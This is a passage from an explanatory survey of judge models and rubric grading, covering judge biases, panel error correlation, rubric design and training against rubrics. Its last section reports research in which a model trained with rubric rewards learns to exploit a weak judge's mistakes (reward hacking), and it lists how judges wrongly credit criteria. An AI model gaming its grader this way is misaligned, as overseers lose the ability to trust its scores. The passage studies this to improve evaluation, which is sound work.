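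Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and defined self-preference as the difference:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On one maths test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 32.9% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 38%, so its self-preference was slightly negative. Without the second figure as a control, the first would look like bias. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1% and other models' about 34%, a self-preference of 20 points, though it had got only 20 questions wrong. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. The remainder tended to be larger in bigger models.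 Most of the models dated from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear whether the bias has shrunk since.

Judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues compared the support each family's answers got from that family's judge with the support they got from the other judges, without letting any judge grade its own text. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the rest. All four families showed such a gap, which averaged 6.7 percentage points and persisted after the researchers controlled for length and for human ratings of quality. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token. The average gap is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard, so the choice of judge could plausibly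 change which model ranks first.

### Why rankings agree when grades do not

Despite these biases, judge models often agree almost perfectly on which models are best. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges graded models on open-ended legal tasks, and their rankings scored 0.984 on a scale of agreement from 0 to 1. Such agreement on rankings is not evidence that the individual grades are reliable.

Song and colleagues measured both. They took 32 models and 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then graded every answer from 1 to 10 at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. That makes 32 × 100 × 3 × 11, or 105,600 evaluations. They compared the judges in three ways:

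| What the judges have to agree on | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking of the 32 models | Rank correlation | 0.99 |
| Which of one model's answers are better | Correlation | 0.72 |
| The exact scores for those answers | Intraclass correlation | 0.67 |

The intraclass correlation falls if one judge is more severe than another, even when both put the answers in the same order.

A calculation shows how the first two figures can differ. Suppose one model's answers deserve a 7 and another's deserve a 6, and each judge adds a random error to every score, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Given one answer from each model, a judge will rank the better one first about 68% of the time. Two such judges will agree on the order only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging over 100 answers cuts the error from 1.5 to 0.15, so both judges will almost always rank the better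 model first. The models in the study were also much further apart, with average scores from 1.2 to 7.8, because eight of them had no training in following instructions.

Averaging across judges does not remove a bias they share, such as a preference for headings. Judges can therefore agree almost perfectly on a ranking and still be wrong in the same way.

The judges agreed least about the best writing. Across models, agreement tended to fall as quality rose (a rank correlation of −0.51), and the intraclass correlation was only 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest average score. Song and colleagues think that judges rely on surface features, which are enough to identify bad writing but not to separate good answers. Some of the disagreement could also come from a model's answers being similar in quality, because the same random errors then change their order more, but under either explanation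 it is hard to tell two good answers apart.

Even the 0.72 may overstate how much the judges agree, because they all used the same checklist. However, judges do sometimes agree on single answers. The three judges in *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) gave the same ranking of seven ways to get AI agents to work together, and they also gave similar scores to individual cases. But similar scores are weaker evidence of agreement if most cases deserve about the same score.

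### Ranking the arguments in a debate

Judges disagree more when they have to take in a long exchange at once. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) had six judge models read whole debates on public questions, such as whether to break up technology monopolies, and rank the arguments. Each debate contained 20 or 40 arguments, all written by language models. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of arguments that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was between 0.31 and 0.34, so two judges ordered about two thirds of the pairs the same way, when guessing would give half. One argument for requiring warrants before police searches came 5th with one judge and 20th with another.

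GRASP, the method that gives the paper its name, asks the judges for something smaller. For each pair of arguments, a judge scores from 0 to 1 how strongly one attacks the other. A formula then works out the strength s of every argument:

s_j = (1 + 0.6 × Σ D_kj s_k) / (1 + Σ W_ij s_i)

W_ij is the strength with which argument i attacks argument j. D_kj is how strongly argument k defends j by attacking j's attackers. The method calculates it by multiplying the strength of k's attack on an attacker by the strength of that attacker's attack on j. Because each strength depends on the others, a program repeats the calculation until the values converge.

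Suppose argument B attacks argument A with strength 0.8 and nothing attacks B. Then B has strength 1 and A has strength 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Now add argument C, which attacks B with strength 0.5. B falls to 1/1.5, or about 0.67. C also defends A by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so A rises to (1 + 0.6 × 0.4)/(1 + 0.8 × 0.67), or about 0.81.

With rankings calculated this way, τ between judges rose to 0.62, so they ordered about 81% of pairs the same way. The warrant argument now came first for five judges and second for the sixth. Telling the judges what kind of strength to look for, without using the formula, raised τ only to 0.39 in one type of debate and lowered it to 0.06 in the other. Breaking the task into small questions therefore made the grades more reliable.

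It is less clear whether GRASP made the judgments more valid. Its scores barely correlate with human ratings of how convincing an argument is, and Misra and colleagues say that the method does not measure truth either. A false claim that nobody in the debate attacks would get a high score. The method is also laborious, since a debate with 40 arguments needs 1,560 separate attack scores. The judges were mostly small, fast models, so stronger ones might agree more on the whole-debate task.

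### Panels of judges

A majority vote among several judges can be more accurate than a single judge, but only if the judges make different errors. Suppose each of nine judges picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right 70% of the time, no more often than a single judge.

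Real panels fall in between. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the source of the finding that Gupta and Joshi cite, measured φ at 0.391 for nine models from seven families. The panel was therefore worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with errors like these could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

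The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all give the same wrong answer. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and picking one model per family did not help. The two most similar models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different companies.

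Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. All of Kohli's tasks also had fixed labels to choose from, so the figure could differ for essays. But the overlap was about as large when the nine models chose between whole answers, and in that case the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

A panel can be useful even if it is worth only a few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations that were together worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat each configuration on its own. A panel also helps because developers usually don't know in advance which judge is best.

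Shared errors do more harm when the judge shares them with the model it is grading. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, studied 18 models and found that judges were more likely to approve a model's wrong answers if the two tended to fail on the same questions (a correlation of about 0.5). Giving such judges less weight in a panel of three raised accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%. But weighting judges only by their accuracy raised it to 88.1%, so correcting for shared errors added 0.1 percentage points.

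### What judge models are good for

One reason to use judge models is that they are cheap. In April 2026, a million tokens of input cost $5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.15 for GPT-4o-mini, according to Norman and colleagues. If a comparison takes 2,000 tokens, judging 1,000 pairs in both orders costs about $20 with Opus and 60 cents with GPT-4o-mini, plus a little for generating the verdicts. The verdicts are also highly repeatable at a temperature of zero, with an average repeatability of 0.94 on MT-Bench.

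Judges have also become much better at spotting mistakes. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer from a pair. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did so 67% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 96% of the time, even though Norman and colleagues had switched off the built-in reasoning of several newer models for the test.

When a question has no right answer, a judge model's agreement with experts is best compared with how often experts agree with each other. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, compare research proposals. A judge and a person gave the same verdict 64% to 65% of the time, while two people did so only 44% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie, and opposite preferences were rare (7% to 10%) for both kinds of pair. The two judges agreed with each other 82% of the time, which could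 mean that they applied the same good standard or had the same biases.

Judges do not always agree with human raters as well as another person does. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) held out one human rater at a time and tested whether a judge agreed with the remaining raters as well as that person did. On summaries of code, descriptions of code changes and code readability, the best judges from earlier studies did worse overall than the held-out person, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on them. The paper also notes an earlier finding that judges can appear to beat humans on the items that humans dispute most. When people agree only 44% of the time, as they did on the research proposals, a judge can match a person while often disagreeing with the other raters.

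This evidence supports using judge models to compare systems over many answers when the systems differ substantially, to detect when a new version of a model is clearly worse, and to screen out bad answers so that people can review the rest. A developer should still swap the order of the answers, strip the formatting where possible, and choose a judge from a different family than the models under test. The evidence gives much weaker support for using a judge to rank two models of nearly equal quality, because the judge's bias toward headings or toward models from its own family can decide the result.

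Training is the most demanding use of a judge. GRPO depends on small differences between one model's answers to the same prompt, which is where judges agree least. Random errors would mostly slow learning, as the experiment with reversed rewards suggested. A bias toward markdown or a confident tone is more dangerous, because every judge on a panel may share it and the model in training can learn to exploit it.

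## Rubrics: turning a judgement into separate criteria

A judge model that gives an overall verdict decides in one step what matters in an answer, how much each thing matters and how well the answer does. Nobody can tell from the score whether bold headings changed the verdict. With a rubric, someone decides the first two beforehand by writing a list of weighted criteria, and the judge model only checks which ones the answer meets. Schools and universities have marked essays this way for decades.

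A criterion can require an answer to include something, such as advice to see a doctor (a presence criterion), or to avoid something, such as a false claim (an absence criterion). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric "atomic" if every criterion is a yes-or-no question and "analytic" if the grader rates broader qualities, such as clarity, separately. Developers use the resulting scores in benchmarks and, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed, as rewards in training.

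### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, has a rubric for each conversation, made up of criteria that each check one thing. For a message about chest pain, one criterion might be that the reply tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm. Experts wrote the criteria, which is expensive. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) notes that a dataset of this kind can require hundreds of physicians.

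*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, has a research set of longer problems. For this set, 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote problems from their own fields that should take at least three to five hours to solve. Each problem came with a full solution and a 10-point rubric. At least two other experts reviewed each problem, and if the writer and a reviewer could not agree, they threw it out. OpenAI published 60 of the more than 200 problems.

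The points are for intermediate steps as well as the result. In a problem about waves in a plasma, one point is for restricting the analysis to the first two harmonics and another is for finding the correct equation for the wave's frequency. Some chemistry criteria also give half a point for a partial explanation.

An answer with 7 points or more counts as a success. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 shared the top score, each succeeding on 25% of the problems, averaged over 30 trials. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the benchmark's other set, which consists of olympiad questions with short answers that a grader can match against a key. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5, so the leading models would probably score well above 25% today. It is also hard to compare the 25% with human performance, because Wang and colleagues did not test any scientists on the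 problems.

The pass mark discards information because an answer with 6.5 points counts the same as one with none. It can also magnify small grading errors. If the random error in the judge's totals has a standard deviation of one point, an answer that deserves 6 will pass about one time in six.

Because expert rubrics are expensive, many developers have a language model write the criteria. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), Tkachenko and colleagues compare rubrics from two earlier rubric-writing models with expert rubrics for the same prompts. The models reproduced only 25% to 44% of the experts' criteria, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. This doesn't prove that the machine-written rubrics were bad, because different criteria can rank answers in the same order, so the researchers also compare the rankings. Rankings from their own method, Rubricon, agreed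 with those from the expert rubrics 9% better than the next-best method's did.

### Scoring the bus-lane answers

A common way to turn the verdicts into a score is

score = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

where the sum ignores minus signs. Here is a rubric that a busy council official might write for the question about the bus lane:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer B | Answer C |
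|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the school holidays | 5 | yes | yes |
| Mentions diversion onto side streets | 3 | no | yes |
| Mentions the weather | 2 | no | yes |
| Contains a false figure | −4 | no | yes |

The weights add up to 14. Answer B, which used the previous year's counts to show that the holidays could explain nearly all of the fall, gets (5 + 4)/14, or 0.64. Answer C, the long list with the made-up 23%, gets (5 + 3 + 2)/14, or 0.71. So the rubric gives the higher score to the answer the quick reader preferred, even though each verdict is correct and Answer C lost four points for the false figure.

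Small changes reverse the order:

| Version of the rubric | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Weight of the false figure raised from 4 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| First criterion changed to "compares the fall with the same months last year" | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The first change is only a matter of degree, and it's hard to say why a weight should be 6 rather than 4. The weights tend to be round numbers. Tkachenko and colleagues, for example, label each criterion critical, major or minor and give it a weight of 5, 3 or 1.

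Rewording the criterion does more, because an answer can meet "Mentions the school holidays" with a single sentence on the topic, whereas the new wording requires a piece of reasoning. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) likewise lists ambiguity and how finely the criteria divide the task among the factors that affect results. But to write the better criterion, the official first had to look at last year's counts and realize what they meant, which is most of the work of answering the question.

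The absence criterion catches the 23% only if the judge model detects that the figure has no basis. Otherwise, Answer C gets 14 out of 14.

Answer A, the one-line guess, gets 4/14 only because it contains no false figure, and a blank page would get the same score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software for rubric grading that avoids this by subtracting the penalties and dividing by the positive weights alone. This gives 5/10 for Answer B, 6/10 for Answer C and 0 for a blank page. For any one rubric with positive weights, the two formulas put answers in the same order, except that Autorubric sets every negative total to zero.

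### All the criteria at once, or one at a time

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The judge model gets the question, the answer and a single criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. A program repeats this for every criterion and combines the verdicts using the weights. Autorubric works this way by default, because a judge that considers criteria together can let a good impression on one affect its verdict on the next. It also lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and it asks for a short reason with each verdict so that people can check for mistakes. In FrontierScience, the judge model reads the whole rubric and returns one number out of ten.

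Judging each criterion separately sounds more careful, but it doesn't always give better scores. At RAND, an American research organization, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods on four benchmarks that experts had graded, using five language models as judges:

- a single rubric
- metaprompting, in which a model helps to write the grading instructions
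- a list of items for the judge to go through
- criteria decomposition, which splits the rubric into separate criteria
- DSPy, software that tunes the instructions automatically.

Error here is the average distance from the experts' scores, adjusted for the length of the scale. The single rubric reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Decomposition consistently did worse than the simpler approaches, and metaprompting and DSPy often added noise. The list of items showed some promise for small models and for long lists of criteria.

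By contrast, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that checking several criteria together saves work but lowers accuracy. The two results may be compatible. RAND compared scores for whole answers, where a wrong "yes" on one criterion can cancel a wrong "no" on another, while Peng and colleagues counted every wrong verdict. Their material was also very long, which makes it harder to check several criteria at once. A developer who needs only a total has good reason to start by checking criteria together, but one who wants to know which criteria a model fails needs the individual verdicts to be right.

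### How often the verdicts are right

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench to measure this. It contains 2,458 pairs of a long output and a criterion, with a human verdict on each. About two thirds of the outputs are research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and the rest are records of coding agents averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every pair, agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.81) and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

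The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the output meets and on criteria that it doesn't, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would get 50%. The best judges were about as accurate as people. On research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, and people scored 94.5% against the final labels. On coding, the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, and people scored 90.5%.

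These impressive figures come from favourable conditions. Before building the benchmark, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including any that called for a subjective preference. A rubric for a policy memo or a moral argument would need some subjective criteria. Most judges were also less accurate about logic than about format. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 86.4% on logic and 95.1% on format in the research reports, although Gemini did equally well on both.

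One of their examples, condensed from a real case, shows how an absence criterion can go wrong. A coding assistant had hidden instructions not to reveal passwords and not to mention that rule. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused and explained that a strict rule prevented it. The criterion required the assistant to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge model passed the response as a proper refusal, even though the explanation revealed the rule.

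Small error rates also add up over a long rubric. If a judge is right about each criterion 94.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake on more than half of the answers it grades against 14 criteria. Many of those mistakes will barely change the score. But in the bus-lane example, wrongly crediting Answer B with mentioning the weather would raise its score to 11/14, above Answer C's.

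Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade reports on AI research written by three commercial systems, using a benchmark with an average of 14 criteria per question. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the 5,586 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Both ranked the three systems in the same order, but one gave OpenAI's system a score of 0.62 and the other gave it 0.77. Judges who give overall verdicts also agree much more on rankings than on grades.

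The judges disagreed on 14% to 15% of the criteria that involved listing things or going into depth, but on 27.9% of those that involved critical analysis. This is a bad sign for grading thorough reasoning, because the criteria closest to it seem to be the least reliable.

In a second test, Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 artificial chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. For helpfulness and three other qualities rated on a scale, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. It recognized only 14% of the replies that were too long.

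A mixture of judges may not fix this. Earlier evidence suggested that a panel of nine judges giving overall verdicts was worth only about two independent votes, and judging separate criteria doesn't seem to make the votes much more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a later study by the same pair, gave five judges 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion. Three of the judges were fast, cheap language models. The other two were "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of answers without explaining their choice, so one might expect them to make different mistakes.

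The judges mostly made the same errors. When one of the decision models, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its error 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models repeated the errors too. On all seven sets of texts rated by level, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human ratings. Some of that gap may come from conventions the raters shared but nobody wrote into the criteria, and some from noise in the ratings.

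On HealthBench, the five judges matched the majority of the human raters on 70% to 80% of the criteria, well below the RuVerBench figures. This is perhaps because the judges were cheaper models and because a majority vote on a medical reply is a less settled standard than a label that people have rechecked. A difference of a point or two between models on HealthBench therefore deserves some suspicion, particularly if the judge tends to err in favour of one model's way of writing.

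### When there is no official answer

Exams are a useful test of rubrics because many come with official answers, which an experimenter can withhold. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) gave 24 open-ended questions from national exams in Taiwan to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three reasoning-effort settings. These six versions answered the questions and then graded all the answers, three times each. Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, along with any criteria and levels.

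With the full rubric, the choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. More powerful judges gave nearly the same grades as cheap ones. There was also no sign that length raised scores. Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's but scored about the same on average (0.875 against 0.868).

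Lin then took parts of the rubric away for twelve of the questions and had the judges grade the same answers again. The figures are intraclass correlations, which would be 1 if it made no difference who did the grading:

| What the judges had besides the question | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Nothing | 0.628 |

Without any guidance, scores also rose by 0.074 of full marks. The score gap between good and bad answers remained on a mathematics question and a civics question, probably because the judges could work out the answers themselves. On questions where a judge needed the official answer to spot a mistake, the gap shrank to about a third of its size. The judge's reasoning effort, which had made almost no difference with guidance, started to matter.

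The experiment shows that criteria add little when the judge already has the official answer. Lin didn't test a judge that has the criteria but not the answer, which is the case that matters most for non-verifiable tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well criteria can replace an official answer.

The closest evidence comes from the language essays, for which the exam boards publish no official answers. Three of the twelve questions were essays of this kind, and all three had detailed criteria, one with 26 levels. With every kind of guidance, the judges still scored the six writers' essays within 0.04 of each other. The essays may have been equally good, but no human examiner marked them, so there is no way to tell.

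Many FrontierScience criteria are pieces of an official answer, such as a formula the solution must reach. The better wording for the bus-lane rubric was also a piece of the answer. This suggests that such criteria work because someone has already solved the problem. For a question such as whether it was wrong to break a promise to a dying relative, the rubric's author can write only a general criterion, like "responds to the strongest objection", and the judge has to decide which objection is strongest. Reliability would then probably be closer to 0.628 than to 0.888, and would depend more on how good the judge is at moral philosophy.

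An expert could write a reference answer anyway. This would likely make the grades more reliable, but the judge might mark down a well-argued answer that reached a different conclusion, which is how Answer B failed when the answer key was "yes".

### Learning the criteria from expert writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (September 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta tried using good human writing as another source of criteria. They removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from each of a set of published computer-science papers and had a language model write a replacement of similar length. They then asked judge models to choose between the replacement and the original.

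The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models did the writing and the judging. Adding a rubric with criteria that GPT-5.6 generated for each section made this worse, and the model's version scored higher every time.

The reason is the same as in the bus lane example. The generated criteria listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so the judge rewarded sections that squeezed in the whole paper. The human authors lost points for material they had deliberately left out.

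Li and colleagues then improved the instructions for generating rubrics, in a loop:

1. A language model writes rubrics by following the current instructions.
2. A judge model scores the human and machine-written sections with those rubrics.
3. Another model sees where the machine-written sections still win, and revises the instructions.

The work started with 52 examples from 13 papers, five of which were kept aside for testing. The new criteria rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose. On the five test papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human-written sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for machine-written ones.

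This is good evidence that the choice of criteria can decide the winner, but weaker evidence that the new criteria are valid, because the process aimed to rank human writing first. A rubric could do that by penalizing habits typical of language models, whether or not they make the writing worse. Li and colleagues told the revising model to look for real differences in quality instead, and the resulting criteria read like advice from a sensible editor. The process still assumes that the published sections were better, which is plausible for selected papers.

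The human evidence is limited. The researchers trained a model with the new rubrics, then did a blind comparison of its sections with the untrained version's, for papers they had written themselves. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) adds a similar comparison for stories, which the trained model won 19 to 1. It therefore counts 38 human judgments behind the claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, to have solved the problem of "AI slop". All 38 compared two versions of a model, and none compared the model's sections with the human originals, which is the comparison the judges had supposedly got wrong.

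The method also worked less well on Wikipedia articles. Novaknown reports that training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where human writing scores 10, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

### Can anyone list good reasoning in advance?

Suppose a fourth answer about the bus lane points out that the traffic counter was broken for the first week of July, according to the city's maintenance log. This could matter more than the holidays, the weather and the side streets combined. Under the official's rubric, the answer scores 4/14, the same as a blank page. People value good reasoning partly because it turns up things they had not thought of, but a rubric written beforehand can contain only what its author thought of. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work which also found that complex goals are hard to capture in fixed rubrics.

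One reply is to write some of the criteria after reading the answers. Rubricon automates this. It has one model try to satisfy every criterion in a draft rubric, has a second model identify what the result still lacks, and turns those gaps into new criteria. It also samples answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and drops any criterion that the weaker model meets clearly more often. This should catch many omissions. But if only the weaker model identifies the broken counter, the method may drop that criterion, and if no model does, the criterion may never appear. A person who reads the answers and adds criteria can do better, but they make much of the judgement while doing so, and the rubric mainly records it.

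Another reply is that criteria need not describe specific content. "Identifies the fact that would most change the conclusion, and checks it" would give credit for the broken counter as well as for the school holidays. Meta's learned criteria similarly became shorter and less tied to each paper. The drawback, as Lin's experiment suggests, is that the judge now has to know which fact matters most. The two judges in the Autorubric study already disagreed on more than a quarter of the criteria about critical analysis.

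A different defence is that a rubric doesn't have to be complete. An exam covers only part of a course, yet students who know the subject tend to do well on it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics, using a statistical model from educational testing. It estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, then infers an answer's quality from which criteria it meets, rather than adding up points that someone has assigned. The method assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. That is reasonable for most answers, but it fails for the one about the broken counter, which is better because it ignores the usual list.

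The objection therefore matters most for the best and most original answers, and much less for routine ones. A developer can still use a rubric to detect that a medical chatbot didn't mention an ambulance, or that a research report left out half of what the user asked for. If original answers matter, the developer can have experts read a sample of the low-scoring answers, since an unexpected insight would score low.

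## What happens when models are trained against rubrics

A bad criterion may rank two models in the wrong order in a benchmark, but it does more harm in training, because the model learns to write whatever the criterion rewards. Developers take this risk because rubrics let them use reinforcement learning on questions that have no answer key, and the early results were encouraging.

### From rubric score to reward

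The model in training writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a judge model scores each of them against that prompt's rubric. The score, between 0 and 1, is the reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group, just as it does for maths problems. Here is what it would make of the three bus-lane answers under the official's original rubric, and under the version that asks for a comparison with the same months last year:

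| | Original rubric: reward | Value in training | Reworded rubric: reward | Value in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (confident guess) | 0.29 | −1.40 | 0.29 | −0.93 |
| Answer B (weighs the rival cause) | 0.64 | +0.51 | 0.64 | +1.39 |
| Answer C (long list, false figure) | 0.71 | +0.89 | 0.36 | −0.46 |

The original rubric reinforces Answer B, but it reinforces Answer C and its made-up statistic more strongly. Rewording one criterion makes training discourage Answer C instead.

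Partial scores also help on hard prompts. When every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from an exact checker, but a rubric can still give more credit to an attempt that got halfway.

*Rubrics as Rewards*, from the data company Scale AI, tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per question, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. Compared with training on the same kind of rating without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

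A further experiment shows where the gains came from. The researchers trained on some of HealthBench's medical conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing besides the question and the answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8 |
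| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the largest gain. A rubric written without a reference answer worked equally well, which is promising for questions that don't have one. But medicine is a favourable case, because the model that wrote the rubric already had a lot of medical knowledge. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

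GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and graded the results on HealthBench, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have scored higher even if its answers were no better. This objection doesn't apply to the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which combining exact checks on closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones beat either kind of reward alone.

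### Measuring how a model exploits its judge

Finding out how much of a rise in rubric score is real improvement requires grading the same answers with a better judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, did this for medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric.

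They ran each kind of training twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which *Rubrics as Rewards* had used. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model that costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its verdicts never affected the training. Before training began, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

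Their main measure is the exploitation rate. At intervals of 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then worked out

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the whole panel rejects the last two, the rate is (3 + 2)/10, or 50%. The measure is conservative because the rejection must be unanimous. If one panel member accepts the criterion with a weight of 3, it no longer counts as exploited and the rate falls to 20%.

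| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score during medical training | 29.3 (step 200) | 31.9 (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

By the end of the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of what the weak judge was newly rewarding. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned better scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

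Some of this climb could happen even if the model learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses. A judge that makes random mistakes will always credit a few criteria wrongly, and those mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits once real improvements become rare. But random mistakes lower scores as well as raise them, so they can't explain why the weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

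Training with the weak judge improved the model overall. The original model scored 21.4 on HealthBench, and the trained model was well above that even at step 450. By then it had lost about a fifth of its best gain, but anyone watching only the training judge's score would have thought it was still improving.

### Three ways to pass a criterion without meeting it

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case, and the descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. One criterion for the bus-lane question can illustrate all three: "Compares the fall with the same months last year and says what this implies about the bus lane."

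- **Accepting part of a requirement (36.0%).** An answer notes that traffic also fell by 14% last year and stops there. The judge passes it, although the answer never says what this implies.
- **Treating something unstated as stated (34.6%).** An answer says that the holidays probably explain the fall, so the lane made little difference. The judge assumes that a comparison with last year lies behind this and credits it.
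- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** An answer remarks that traffic varies with the seasons and that this complicates the picture. This is on the right topic, and the judge accepts it as the comparison.

The judge already had instructions to fail a criterion if any part was missing, so clearer instructions would probably not prevent the errors in the first group. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. This fits the earlier finding that judge models tend to share their mistakes. The errors in the first group are worrying for anyone interested in thorough reasoning, because the missing part is often the reason behind a recommendation or the contrast that gives a fact its meaning.

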